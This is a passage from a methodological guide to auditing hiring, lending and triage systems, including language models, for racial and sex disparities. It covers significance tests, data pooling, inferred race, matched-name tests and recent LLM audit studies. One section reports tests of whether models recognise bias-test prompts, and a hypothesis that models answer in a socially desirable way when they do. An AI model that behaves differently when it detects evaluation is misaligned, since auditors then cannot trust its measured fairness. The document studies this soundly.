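Here p is the selection rate for both groups combined. The denominator of the second formula is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce if both groups had the same underlying rate. A z of 1.96 means the observed gap is 1.96 times the standard error. If there were no real difference, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about 5% of the time, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

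Suppose a screening tool serves two large jobs and a small one.

| | Black applicants passed | White applicants passed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.71 | 9.1 |
| Job B | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.60 | 9.1 |
| A and B pooled | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1,000 of 2,000 (50%) | 1.00 | 0 |
| Job C | 7 of 20 (35%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.70 | 0.96 |

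In job B, p is 0.4 and the standard error is about 0.022, so a gap of 0.20 gives a z of about 9, which chance cannot plausibly explain. But an auditor who pooled jobs A and B would miss this gap and report a perfect ratio of 1.0, because the gap in favour of Black applicants in job A cancels the gap against them in job B.

Job C has a ratio of 0.70, nearly as bad as job B's, but a z of only about 1. A gap that large would arise by chance about a third of the time. This doesn't clear the tool. With the same pass rates, the result would become significant at about 84 applicants per group, so the sensible response is to collect more data. (With numbers this small, Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, is also safer than the z-test.)

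In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a tool selects 50% of 100,000 people in one group and 49% of 100,000 in another, z is about 4.5, although the ratio of the selection rates is 0.98. Auditors therefore usually require a gap to be both statistically significant and large enough to matter, for example a ratio below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule.

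A z-score also says little about how big the real gap might be. A 95% confidence interval gives a range:

(s₁ − s₂) ± 1.96 × √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n₁ + s₂(1 − s₂)/n₂ )

For Larkfield's approval rates of 60% and 45%, the interval for the gap runs from about 11 to 19 percentage points. Job C has only 40 records, so its interval runs from 15 points in favour of Black applicants to 45 points against them, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

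### Testing many jobs at once

Splitting the data by job solves the pooling problem but makes false positives more likely. An auditor who tests 772 jobs at the 5% threshold should expect about 39 statistically significant gaps even if the tool treats everyone alike.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction deals with this by making the threshold stricter. The auditor first converts each z into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. With m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no bigger than 0.05 times its rank divided by m, and flags every result up to that point. Suppose five jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.041 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one under its threshold, so the auditor flags three jobs, compared with four if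 every p-value were tested against 0.05.

The method aims to keep false alarms to an average of 5% of the results flagged, but it does not correct for the bias that comes from comparing each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. Some group will have the highest rate by luck even when all the true rates are equal, so the other groups' gaps look a little bigger than they are. The effect grows as the auditor adds groups.

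The group that fares worst can also change from one audit run to the next. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, repeated audits of models trained on US census survey data, changing only the random seed, which also changed the rows sampled. In about 58% of comparisons, the combination of race and sex that the model served worst differed between the two runs. Tomar recommends publishing this kind of baseline beside an audit's results, so that readers can see how much the results vary when nothing important has changed.

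### What the pymetrics records showed

The best evidence on pooling in a real system comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants through online games. The records covered December 2018 to December 2022 and included 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the findings.

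Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". Positions received an average of 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to look further at applicants with that label, and the study treats it as a rejection.

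Across all positions combined, the system recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, between the rates for Black and white applicants, is 0.90, which is above four-fifths. Pymetrics's own researchers had also found no gap that would prompt scrutiny in earlier work, but they had reported only aggregate results.

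Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the gap was significant, and they left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
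| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The correction removes most of the apparent problem for Hispanic applicants but leaves a substantial one for Black and Asian applicants. The study also gives the uncorrected figures because a regulator might investigate a single employer, and the other 771 tests would be irrelevant to that investigation.

The affected positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants (39,986) and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants (115,317). If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

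This figure also depends on whether applicants or applications are counted. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, reports that 26% of Black applicants applied to affected positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to these positions. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one is 30.7%.

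When the researchers compared applicants by sex alone, they found few positions with adverse impact, 17 against women and one against men. When they grouped applicants by both race and sex, 43.8% of applications from Black women went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and the figure for Black men was 35.4%. Both are well above the 25.9% for Black applicants as a whole, but part of the increase may come from comparing each group with the most successful of a larger number of groups.

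To show how pooled figures can hide this, Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes Bana's example of a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs, so that the averages look balanced. Bana calls that "roughly the pattern we found". The pattern in the published counts looks less symmetrical. Only four positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, and their pooled rate was still almost six points higher than that of Black applicants. Pooling seems to have hidden the positions with adverse impact mostly by averaging them with many others that had smaller gaps.

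The results are more troubling because pymetrics aimed to remove bias from every model before release. Outside researchers funded by the company inspected seven models and found that all had been constrained during training to avoid adverse impact. A model that passes tests on its developers' data can still have an adverse impact on the people who later apply.

The study covers only one vendor, whose games may not resemble résumé screening, and its records end in 2022. It applies a US legal standard to a worldwide pool in which only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country and more than half gave none. It has no independent measure of who would have done the job well, so it can't establish whether a given model was justified or whether a fairer one was available. It also lacks data on whom employers finally hired.

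The most serious gap is that race is missing for 59.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because they could not count affected people who didn't report their race and had to drop positions where too few applicants did. That is reasonable for the totals, but the ratios in individual positions could be wrong in either direction if applicants who reported their race differed from those who didn't.

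### Rejection by every employer

Group comparisons can't show whether one person is rejected everywhere, a harm that may occur when many employers buy from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues define systemic rejection as receiving a "do not recommend" for every position someone applied to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of those who applied to ten.

Some applicants would be rejected from every position by chance, so the researchers calculated a baseline for how often this would happen if decisions for each position were independent and each position kept its own rejection rate. As a rough illustration, if every position rejected 41.8% of applicants (the average in these records), someone who applied to four would be rejected from all of them about 3% of the time (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). The observed rate of total rejection was above the study's baseline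 for every number of applications.

The way the system works gives reason to expect this. The company stored an applicant's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone at several employers. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies sharing a model could get the same score at both instead of a second, independent assessment.

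For comparison, the researchers analysed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. The independence baseline predicted total rejections well in that experiment, so they suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a feature of centralised screening. The comparison gives only limited support for this, because the invented résumés were designed to be equally appealing. Real applicants vary in ability, and even employers that shared no screening system would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers acknowledge that their lack of data on applicant quality affects this finding, though it doesn't affect the finding on adverse impact.

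The sample for ten positions is also small. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so 4% is about 21 people. The result for four positions is much more reliable because it covers roughly 3,600 rejected people.

The researchers also had pymetrics run a random sample of applicants through 495 models. Each of the 939 people with usable results was recommended by at least 52 models. But when the simulation drew on positions similar to the ones people had actually applied for, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%. If rejections had been independent of one another, 10 would have been enough. Larkfield could not detect any of this from its own records, which cover only its own applicants.

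### When group membership is missing

Asking applicants is the best way to learn their demographic group, provided that answering is voluntary and the decision system never receives the answer. But many people decline to answer, and US credit law generally bars lenders from asking about race. Mortgages are an exception, because a separate statute requires lenders to collect this information. An auditor can therefore count Larkfield's 1,000 Black applicants if Larkfield sells mortgages, but has to estimate that number if it sells personal loans.

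Missing answers bias the result only when the decision to answer is related to the outcome, for example if people with weak applications are more worried about discrimination and leave the box blank. If half of Black applicants decline to state their race, the approval rate among the other half is still accurate if both halves are approved at the same rate.

An auditor can work out how much damage the missing answers could do. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, did this for 116 bias audits published under New York's law, 83% of which lacked race or sex for some applicants. If x applicants have no recorded group, the true selection rate for a group must lie between two extremes:

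selected / (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Suppose a tool selected 100 of 200 applicants known to be Black and 55% of white applicants, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.91. Another 50 applicants have no recorded race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them all, the Black selection rate would fall to 40% and the ratio to 0.73. If it had selected them all instead, the ratio would rise to 1.09.

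By this method, 70% of the ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.80, though Gerchick and colleagues say this worst case is unlikely in practice. When they assumed that applicants with missing demographic data had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure fell to 28%. An auditor with the full records can improve on both estimates, because the decisions are known even where race is not. If the tool rejected only 23 of the 50 applicants of unknown race, the lowest possible rate for Black applicants is 100 out of 223, and the ratio can be no lower than 0.82 if the white rate stays at 55%.

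The New York audits had other problems that no formula can fix. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. Some auditors used invented test data, and in one case the applicants' scores came from a random-number function, so the audit provided no information about the tool.

### Inferring race from surname and address

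When nobody has asked the question, auditors can estimate race from names and addresses. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, as the 2026 paper's title puts it, separates labelling individuals from estimating a disparity across a population. Auditors need only the second. The standard method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used in 2013 to look for racial disparities in car loans. It combines two sets of census figures:

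P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and an applicant with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that contains 4 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that the applicant is Black is (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%.

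The method assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within a racial group. This is doubtful for a category as broad as "Asian", which combines communities that have different surnames and live in different places. The census data are also imperfect. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) notes that the census often undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many rarer minority names.

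The auditor then has to turn probabilities into selection rates. One option is thresholding, which labels our applicant Black and discards the 20% probability that they are not. The errors can be large. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) applied a version that also uses first names to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. It labelled nearly a third of the Black voters as white (140,072 of 433,825).

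The other option is weighting, which counts the applicant as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a white person. This can hide a real disparity. Suppose 1,000 applicants all have that 80% probability, and 800 are Black and 200 are white. The lender approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, 440 people in all. Because every applicant has the same weights, the method estimates an approval rate of 44% for both groups, even though the real rates differ by 20 points. Weighting can detect differences between kinds of surnames and neighbourhoods, but it misses differences between Black and white people who share them.

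McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, show how much this can matter. In North Carolina's voter file, the true gap between Black and white voters in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points, while the most popular BISG estimate was 24.1. Their correction raised the estimate to 48.5. The correction assumes that surname has no effect on the outcome among people of the same race who live in the same place and share the other recorded characteristics. That is sensible for party registration but risky for Larkfield, whose model reads the applicant's name. The assumption fails if surnames affect the model's output, which is what the auditor is worried about.

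Using inferred race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues found that car insurance premiums were about $2.66 a month higher for Black voters than for white voters using reported race, but $3.42 higher using inferred race. Mislabelling alone would have shrunk the gap to $1.71. The rest came from errors that varied by area, because the method tends to assign people to the majority group where they live and premiums also vary by area. The premiums in this dataset depended only on postcode, age and sex, so it probably shows the effect at its strongest.

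Because errors can run in both directions, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it didn't know anyone's race when it chose whom to audit. Even the lower figure is a very large disparity. Among people claiming a tax credit for low earners, Elzayn and colleagues traced much of the gap to a decision to prioritise overclaimed credits over other kinds of underpayment. This is the same sort of problem as predicting health costs instead of illness.

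Readers need to know which of these methods produced a result. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which sets criteria for audits under the New York law, would require auditors to disclose how they obtained demographic data, name the groups they left out, and justify any method they used to infer the data. Larkfield's auditor should also report the share of applicants with no recorded race and the range of results possible given the missing data.

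### What decision records can't show

Even with complete records and perfect information on race, an auditor can't tell from the records alone whether race caused a gap. The gap between Larkfield's approval rates of 60% and 45% has a z of 6.7, so chance doesn't explain it. But suppose the auditor splits the applicants by debt.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
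| Low debt | 560 of 800 (70%) | 350 of 500 (70%) |
| High debt | 40 of 200 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

Within each level of debt, the approval rates are identical. The overall gap arises because more of the Black applicants had high debt. Pooling data across jobs can falsely suggest discrimination in the same way, if one group applies more often to jobs that few applicants get.

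The table doesn't prove equal treatment. If the Black applicants at each level of debt had higher incomes than the white applicants, they should have done better, and equal rates would mean that the system was treating them worse. The auditor could split by income too, or use regression, which estimates the gap that remains after adjusting for many factors at once.

Adjusting for a factor can also hide the disparity the auditor is looking for. If the model favors applicants who have spent five years at one address, and this disadvantages Black applicants, the gap may disappear from the results when the auditor adjusts for time at address. Auditors should therefore publish the raw gap, the adjusted gap and the list of factors they adjusted for, although this list cannot be complete for a language model that also reads personal statements.

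A result that shows no disparity has the same ambiguity. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that similar selection rates don't confirm that a system treats individuals without bias. A model could penalise Black-sounding names in a quarter when Black applicants happened to have stronger finances, and the two effects would cancel. Real records always combine a person's race with their income, address and history, so to find out whether the name alone changes the decision, the auditor has to submit the same application again with a different name.

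## Testing with matched cases

A matched-case test submits cases that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compares the decisions. The method comes from field experiments on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with invented résumés. They sent about 5,000 résumés to 1,300 advertisements between July 2001 and May 2002, according to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*. Each résumé was randomly given a white-sounding or Black-sounding name, so better qualifications couldn't explain a gap in callbacks. The white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks.

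A language model is easier to test this way than an employer. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so experimenters have to vary the résumés too. A model that handles each request separately has no record of the other version, so the auditor can change the name and keep the rest of the résumé identical.

At Larkfield, the test would work like this:

1. The auditor takes complete past applications and removes the applicants' real identities.
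2. For each application, the auditor makes two versions, changing the name everywhere it appears, including the email address and the signature.
3. The auditor submits each version as a separate request, in random order, with the prompt and settings that Larkfield uses for real applicants.
4. The auditor pairs up the answers and counts how often the two versions got different decisions, and in which direction.

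Submitting the versions in random order guards against mistaking changes during the test for bias. If testers submitted all the versions with white-sounding names on Monday and the rest on Tuesday, and the provider updated the model overnight, the effect of the update could look like bias.

The size of the measured gap also depends on which applications the test uses. A model that approves every strong applicant will approve both versions of a strong application, so a bias can only show up near the borderline. But a test made up entirely of borderline cases will find a larger gap than ordinary applicants face. It's best to draw a representative sample of real applications, then add extra borderline cases and report their results separately.

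### What each signal carries with it

Names that suggest a race also suggest a social class, and some are more familiar than others. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) built *AgentFairBench*, a set of test cases for hiring, lending and medical triage. When they checked how the names in it were perceived, they found that perceived class varied with the intended race. A lower score for "Latoya Washington" than for "Emily Johnson" could therefore be a response to class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers in 2001 were inferring class from names, but that may not hold for models.

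An auditor can reduce this problem by choosing names carefully. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) began with 533 full names that survey respondents had rated, 84 of which had complete ratings and clearly signalled one race. For each combination of race and sex, Lukk kept the five names whose ratings for competence and hard work were closest to the average. This removes some of the difference in perceived status, though probably not all of it.

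Using several names per group also reduces the effect of any single name on the result. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) put Indian names on otherwise identical résumés and found no significant difference overall between surnames associated with protected castes and tribes and other surnames. But one model scored the same IT résumé at 55 for "Pooja Nadar" and 78 for "Pooja Duraisamy". An auditor who had used only those two names might have reported a 23-point caste gap.

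Names are only one option, and every signal changes something besides the group.

| Signal | Example | What else it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Latoya Washington" | Perceived class, age and familiarity |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss" | The grammar and tone of the case itself |
| Earlier conversation | A question about converting a Cadillac to electric power | The person's apparent interests and writing style |
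| Explicit statement | "User is a Black male" | How obviously the prompt is about race |

Tests of the same model can reach different conclusions depending on which signal they use. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models, and measured how each signal changed the answers compared with no signal. Two different lists of names signalling the same race changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99. The correlation between dialect and the other signals was only about 0.49. Tests using names or earlier conversations found little or no average gap between Black and white users, but tests using dialect or explicit statements often found one. GPT-5.2's legal advice favoured Black users with some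 signals and disadvantaged them with others.

One explanation is that developers train models to be careful when someone states a person's race, so an explicit label might hide a bias that a name would reveal. Young and Matthews (2026) tested this idea in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* by giving four models the same pain patients with either a stated race and sex or only a name. No difference between groups remained significant after statistical correction in either condition, so the test did not support the idea.

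The auditor should start with the signals that real files contain. Larkfield's applications include a name and a personal statement, so the auditor needs to vary both. Finding no discrimination by name doesn't rule out discrimination against applicants whose dialect shows in the statement.

### McNemar's test

In most pairs, both versions get the same decision. McNemar's test ignores these pairs and looks only at the ones that split. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model approved only the white-named version, and c the number in which it approved only the Black-named version. If the name made no difference, each split would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

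χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Suppose Larkfield's auditor submits 1,000 pairs.

| | Black-named version approved | Black-named version denied |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version approved | 470 | 40 |
| White-named version denied | 20 | 470 |

The gap in approval rates is (40 − 20) / 1,000, or 2 percentage points. The statistic is 19² / 60, or about 6.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. The z-test from the previous section would give a p-value of about 0.37 for the same approval rates (51% and 49%), because it treats the differences between applicants as noise. Pairing removes those differences by comparing each applicant with an exact copy.

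If this is one of 36 comparisons, a p-value of 0.01 isn't low enough to be significant. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.0014. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient, but it would flag this result only if at least ten others also had low p-values. More data could settle the question. If 2,000 pairs split at the same rates, 80 to 40, the p-value would be about 0.0004.

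The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor made all 1,000 pairs by putting different names on 12 applications, an oddity in one application would affect more than 80 pairs. The auditor then has to treat each application as a cluster, for instance by resampling whole applications when calculating the confidence interval.

### Separating bias from noise

Many audits report a flip rate, which is the share of decisions that change when the signal changes. But a model's decisions can also change when the input stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 16 invented patient cases through a model ten times each with identical wording. The decisions differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. A flip rate of 9%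 after a change of name could therefore be entirely noise.

A flip rate no higher than the noise isn't evidence of fairness. Suppose a model approves a borderline applicant 60% of the time under a white-sounding name and 50% of the time under a Black-sounding name. Two runs with the Black-sounding name will disagree half the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). One run with each name will also disagree half the time (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5). The flip rate matches the noise, even though the approval rate is 10 percentage points lower under the Black-sounding name.

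Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this happens:

expected flip rate = average noise rate of the two versions + (difference in approval probability)²

A 10-point bias adds only 1 point to the flip rate, because the rate rises by the square of the difference. The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the example, 30% of pairs favour the white-named version and 20% favour the Black-named one. With 1,000 such pairs, that would be 300 flips against 200, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 0.00001. The test can still miss a bias that hurts Black applicants in some applications and helps them in others, because the flips cancel. To detect such a bias, the auditor has to run each version many times and compare the approval rates for each application.

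Comparing more than two groups can lead to another error, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of groups even when the model has no bias. Morla and colleagues found this error in an early draft of their own work. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups by the typical difference between two identical runs, got about 2.4, and read this as substantial disparity. With six groups and normally distributed noise, the ratio would be about 2.25 without any bias. A fair test compares the gap with the spread across six identical runs.

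After correcting this, they found a small effect in hiring. Names signalling white men scored lowest, and the shift was 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise.

### The 14-model hiring audit

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the paired method to 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They made four pairs of invented candidates for each of 6,006 real entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no to a phone interview. The table shows six of the 14 models.

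| Model | Gap in callback rates | Yes to white-named only | Yes to Black-named only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 2.12 points favouring white names | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 0.61 points favouring Black names | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 3.01 points favouring Black names | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash (2025) | 0.37 points favouring Black names | 926 | 1,016 |
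| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | Not significant | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Not significant | 871 | 904 |

GPT-3.5 favoured white applicants by more than 1.6 points, the gap an earlier experiment had found among 108 large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. Nine significantly favoured Black applicants, and seven of those results remained significant after a Bonferroni correction for 14 models. The two exceptions were Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast.

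The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training pushed models away from the old pattern and, more recently, towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the audit measured only outputs and included just one model from 2023. Release date also doesn't fully explain the differences, since two Llama models released four months apart had gaps of 3.01 and 0.16 points, and the second gap was not statistically significant.

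Because GPT-3.5 recommended callbacks for 91% of candidates, the racial gap looks much larger in rejections than in callbacks. The ratio of callback rates was about 0.98, but Black applicants were about a quarter more likely to be rejected.

The results without a significant gap also hide a lot of instability. GPT-oss-120b gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, or nearly 12%. The flips almost balanced out, but any one of them could still lose a candidate an interview. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, but that doesn't always remove noise, so without repeated runs nobody can tell how many of the flips the names caused.

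### Why audits disagree

The 14-model audit used one format, a yes-or-no decision on a single candidate. Lukk argues the choice of format helps explain why audits contradict one another. Of eight earlier audits Lukk compares, two found that models favoured women and minorities, four found the opposite, and two had mixed results. At least four of the eight tested GPT-3.5 and still reached different conclusions.

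FairFund-Bench varies the format while keeping the material the same. It consists of 600 invented appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk had 14 models rate one appeal from 1 to 5, rank several by priority, and divide $10,000 among them.

When models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favoured minorities. Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the same models ranked appeals side by side, they placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions behind white claimants. Hispanic claimants were 0.044 positions behind, though the interval for that estimate just included zero, and there was no effect for Black claimants. The reversal is therefore clear only for Asian claimants, and the effects are small in both the ratings and the rankings.

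The money test compared a transparent version with a disguised one. In the transparent version, the appeals in a prompt are identical except for the names, so the comparison is obvious. In the disguised version, the appeals describe different problems, and the names rotate among them from one prompt to the next. A tenant with a broken-down car might have a white-sounding name in one prompt and a Black-sounding name in another. No single prompt looks like a test for bias, but each race appears with each problem equally often, so the auditor can still isolate the effect of the names.

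In the transparent race test, the typical model split the money equally every time, and the average gap between white claimants and other groups was $36. In the disguised test, the typical model split it equally in only 2% of prompts, and the gap was $121, about 5% of an average share when four claimants share $10,000.

Lukk concludes that transparent tests understate the disparities models produce in more realistic prompts. The conclusion may be right, but the dollar figures are weaker evidence for it than they appear. They are averages of absolute gaps, which count a $100 gap in either direction as $100, so random variation always raises them. Equal splitting eliminates that variation from the transparent test, but the varied appeals in the disguised test can produce a lot of it. Lukk's design has no placebo test for race, which would show how much of the $121 is due to chance. In such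 a test, the prompts are still disguised, but all the names signal the same group and the auditor assigns them to made-up groups, so any gap must come from chance.

The content of the appeals affected the allocations much more than the names did. People whose need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than people who had brought it on themselves. An auditor comparing real allocations would have to control for such differences before attributing any gap to race.

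### Testing the reversal in hiring, lending and triage

Charitable appeals differ from the decisions that discrimination law covers. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications in each domain from Morla and colleagues' test set, added Lukk's 40 names, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models. The models rated one application, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four applications with ties allowed.

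Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts, comparing Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white applicants, and women with men, in every combination of the three domains and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their main test, which they fixed before collecting any data, was whether the gap between Black and white job applicants reversed when the format changed from rating to ranking. They found no sign that it did, but the interval was too wide to rule out a reversal as large as Lukk's.

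Two follow-up results are more informative. In hiring, models rated Black applicants 0.047 points higher than white applicants, about half of Lukk's figure. The difference was not statistically significant after correction, though four of the five models rated Black applicants higher. For the ranking, Vohra and Ravikiran collected enough extra data to rule out a penalty against Black job applicants of 0.067 positions, the size Lukk had found for Asian claimants. They disclose that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate.

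#### Could the test have found a bias?

A test that finds no disparity may be too weak to detect one. Testers can check this by planting a disparity of known size in the test and seeing whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four in their triage rankings.

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
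| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, but the intervals for the two smallest include zero. The test could therefore reliably detect a disparity of 0.25 but not one of the size in dispute.

Planting a disparity in the results checks the analysis, but it can't show whether the prompts would bring out a bias the model has. To test the prompts, the auditor needs a model with a known bias, either one deliberately altered to have it or an older one with a documented gap, such as GPT-3.5's in hiring. If the prompts reveal no bias in that model, they probably wouldn't reveal a similar one in Larkfield's.

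#### List position and recognition

Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049, but the uncertainty is too great to say that position matters more. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger effect in the other direction. All four of their models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor can't assume which position has the advantage, so each group has to appear equally often in each position.

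Vohra and Ravikiran also showed the models the earlier prompts and asked what the prompts were for. They asked once with a multiple-choice question that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, and once with an open question.

| Applications in the prompt | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, open question |
|---|---|---|
| Identical except for names signalling race | 100% | 89% |
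| Identical except for a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Disguised, with names signalling different races | 70% | 2% |
| Placebo | 74% | 5% |

The multiple-choice figures for disguised prompts are misleading. The models called 74% of the placebo prompts fairness tests, even though these contained no comparison between groups, so the multiple-choice question seems to have led them to that answer. When asked an open question, the models almost never recognised the disguised prompts as fairness tests. These figures don't measure whether models behave differently once they recognise a test.

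The second row of the table also helps interpret Lukk's equal splits. Lukk suggests that these splits may show models recognising a bias test and giving the socially desirable answer, and points out that models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed in the cause of need. But the cause of need is relevant to who should get the money, whereas a hobby isn't relevant to a job application. Vohra and Ravikiran's models tied every set of applications that differed only in race, and also every set that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The simplest explanation, which Lukk also mentions, is that the models gave otherwise identical applications the same rank.

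#### A false alarm

A matched-case test can easily go wrong if the groups get different applications, as happened in one of Vohra and Ravikiran's own checks. When they reworded the instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.42 points below white applicants. The schedule that assigned names to applications caused this gap by pairing Black names with weaker applications more often. Under the original wording, the applications paired with Black names averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those paired with white names. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap almost disappeared. An auditor can catch this mistake by checking that every group gets the same set of applications, including in any smaller sample used for a side test.

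### What remains in dispute

Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't refute Lukk's. They allowed ties in the ranking, while Lukk's instructions didn't provide for them, and forcing a model to choose between near-equals may reveal a preference that a tie would hide. They also used different models. When they ran Lukk's original appeals through their own five models, the two effects they checked were in the same direction as in Lukk's study, but neither was statistically significant. The reversal may be due to something about the appeals, or to chance.

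For Black job applicants, their null result rules out a ranking penalty as large as the one Lukk found, but it can't rule one out in the other comparisons. In lending and triage, the smallest effects they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, two to three times the size of Lukk's penalty. The study relied on names alone and used 12 invented applications per domain, with short prompts and step-by-step reasoning switched off wherever possible. Larkfield's prompt may be much longer, and its model may write out its reasoning first.

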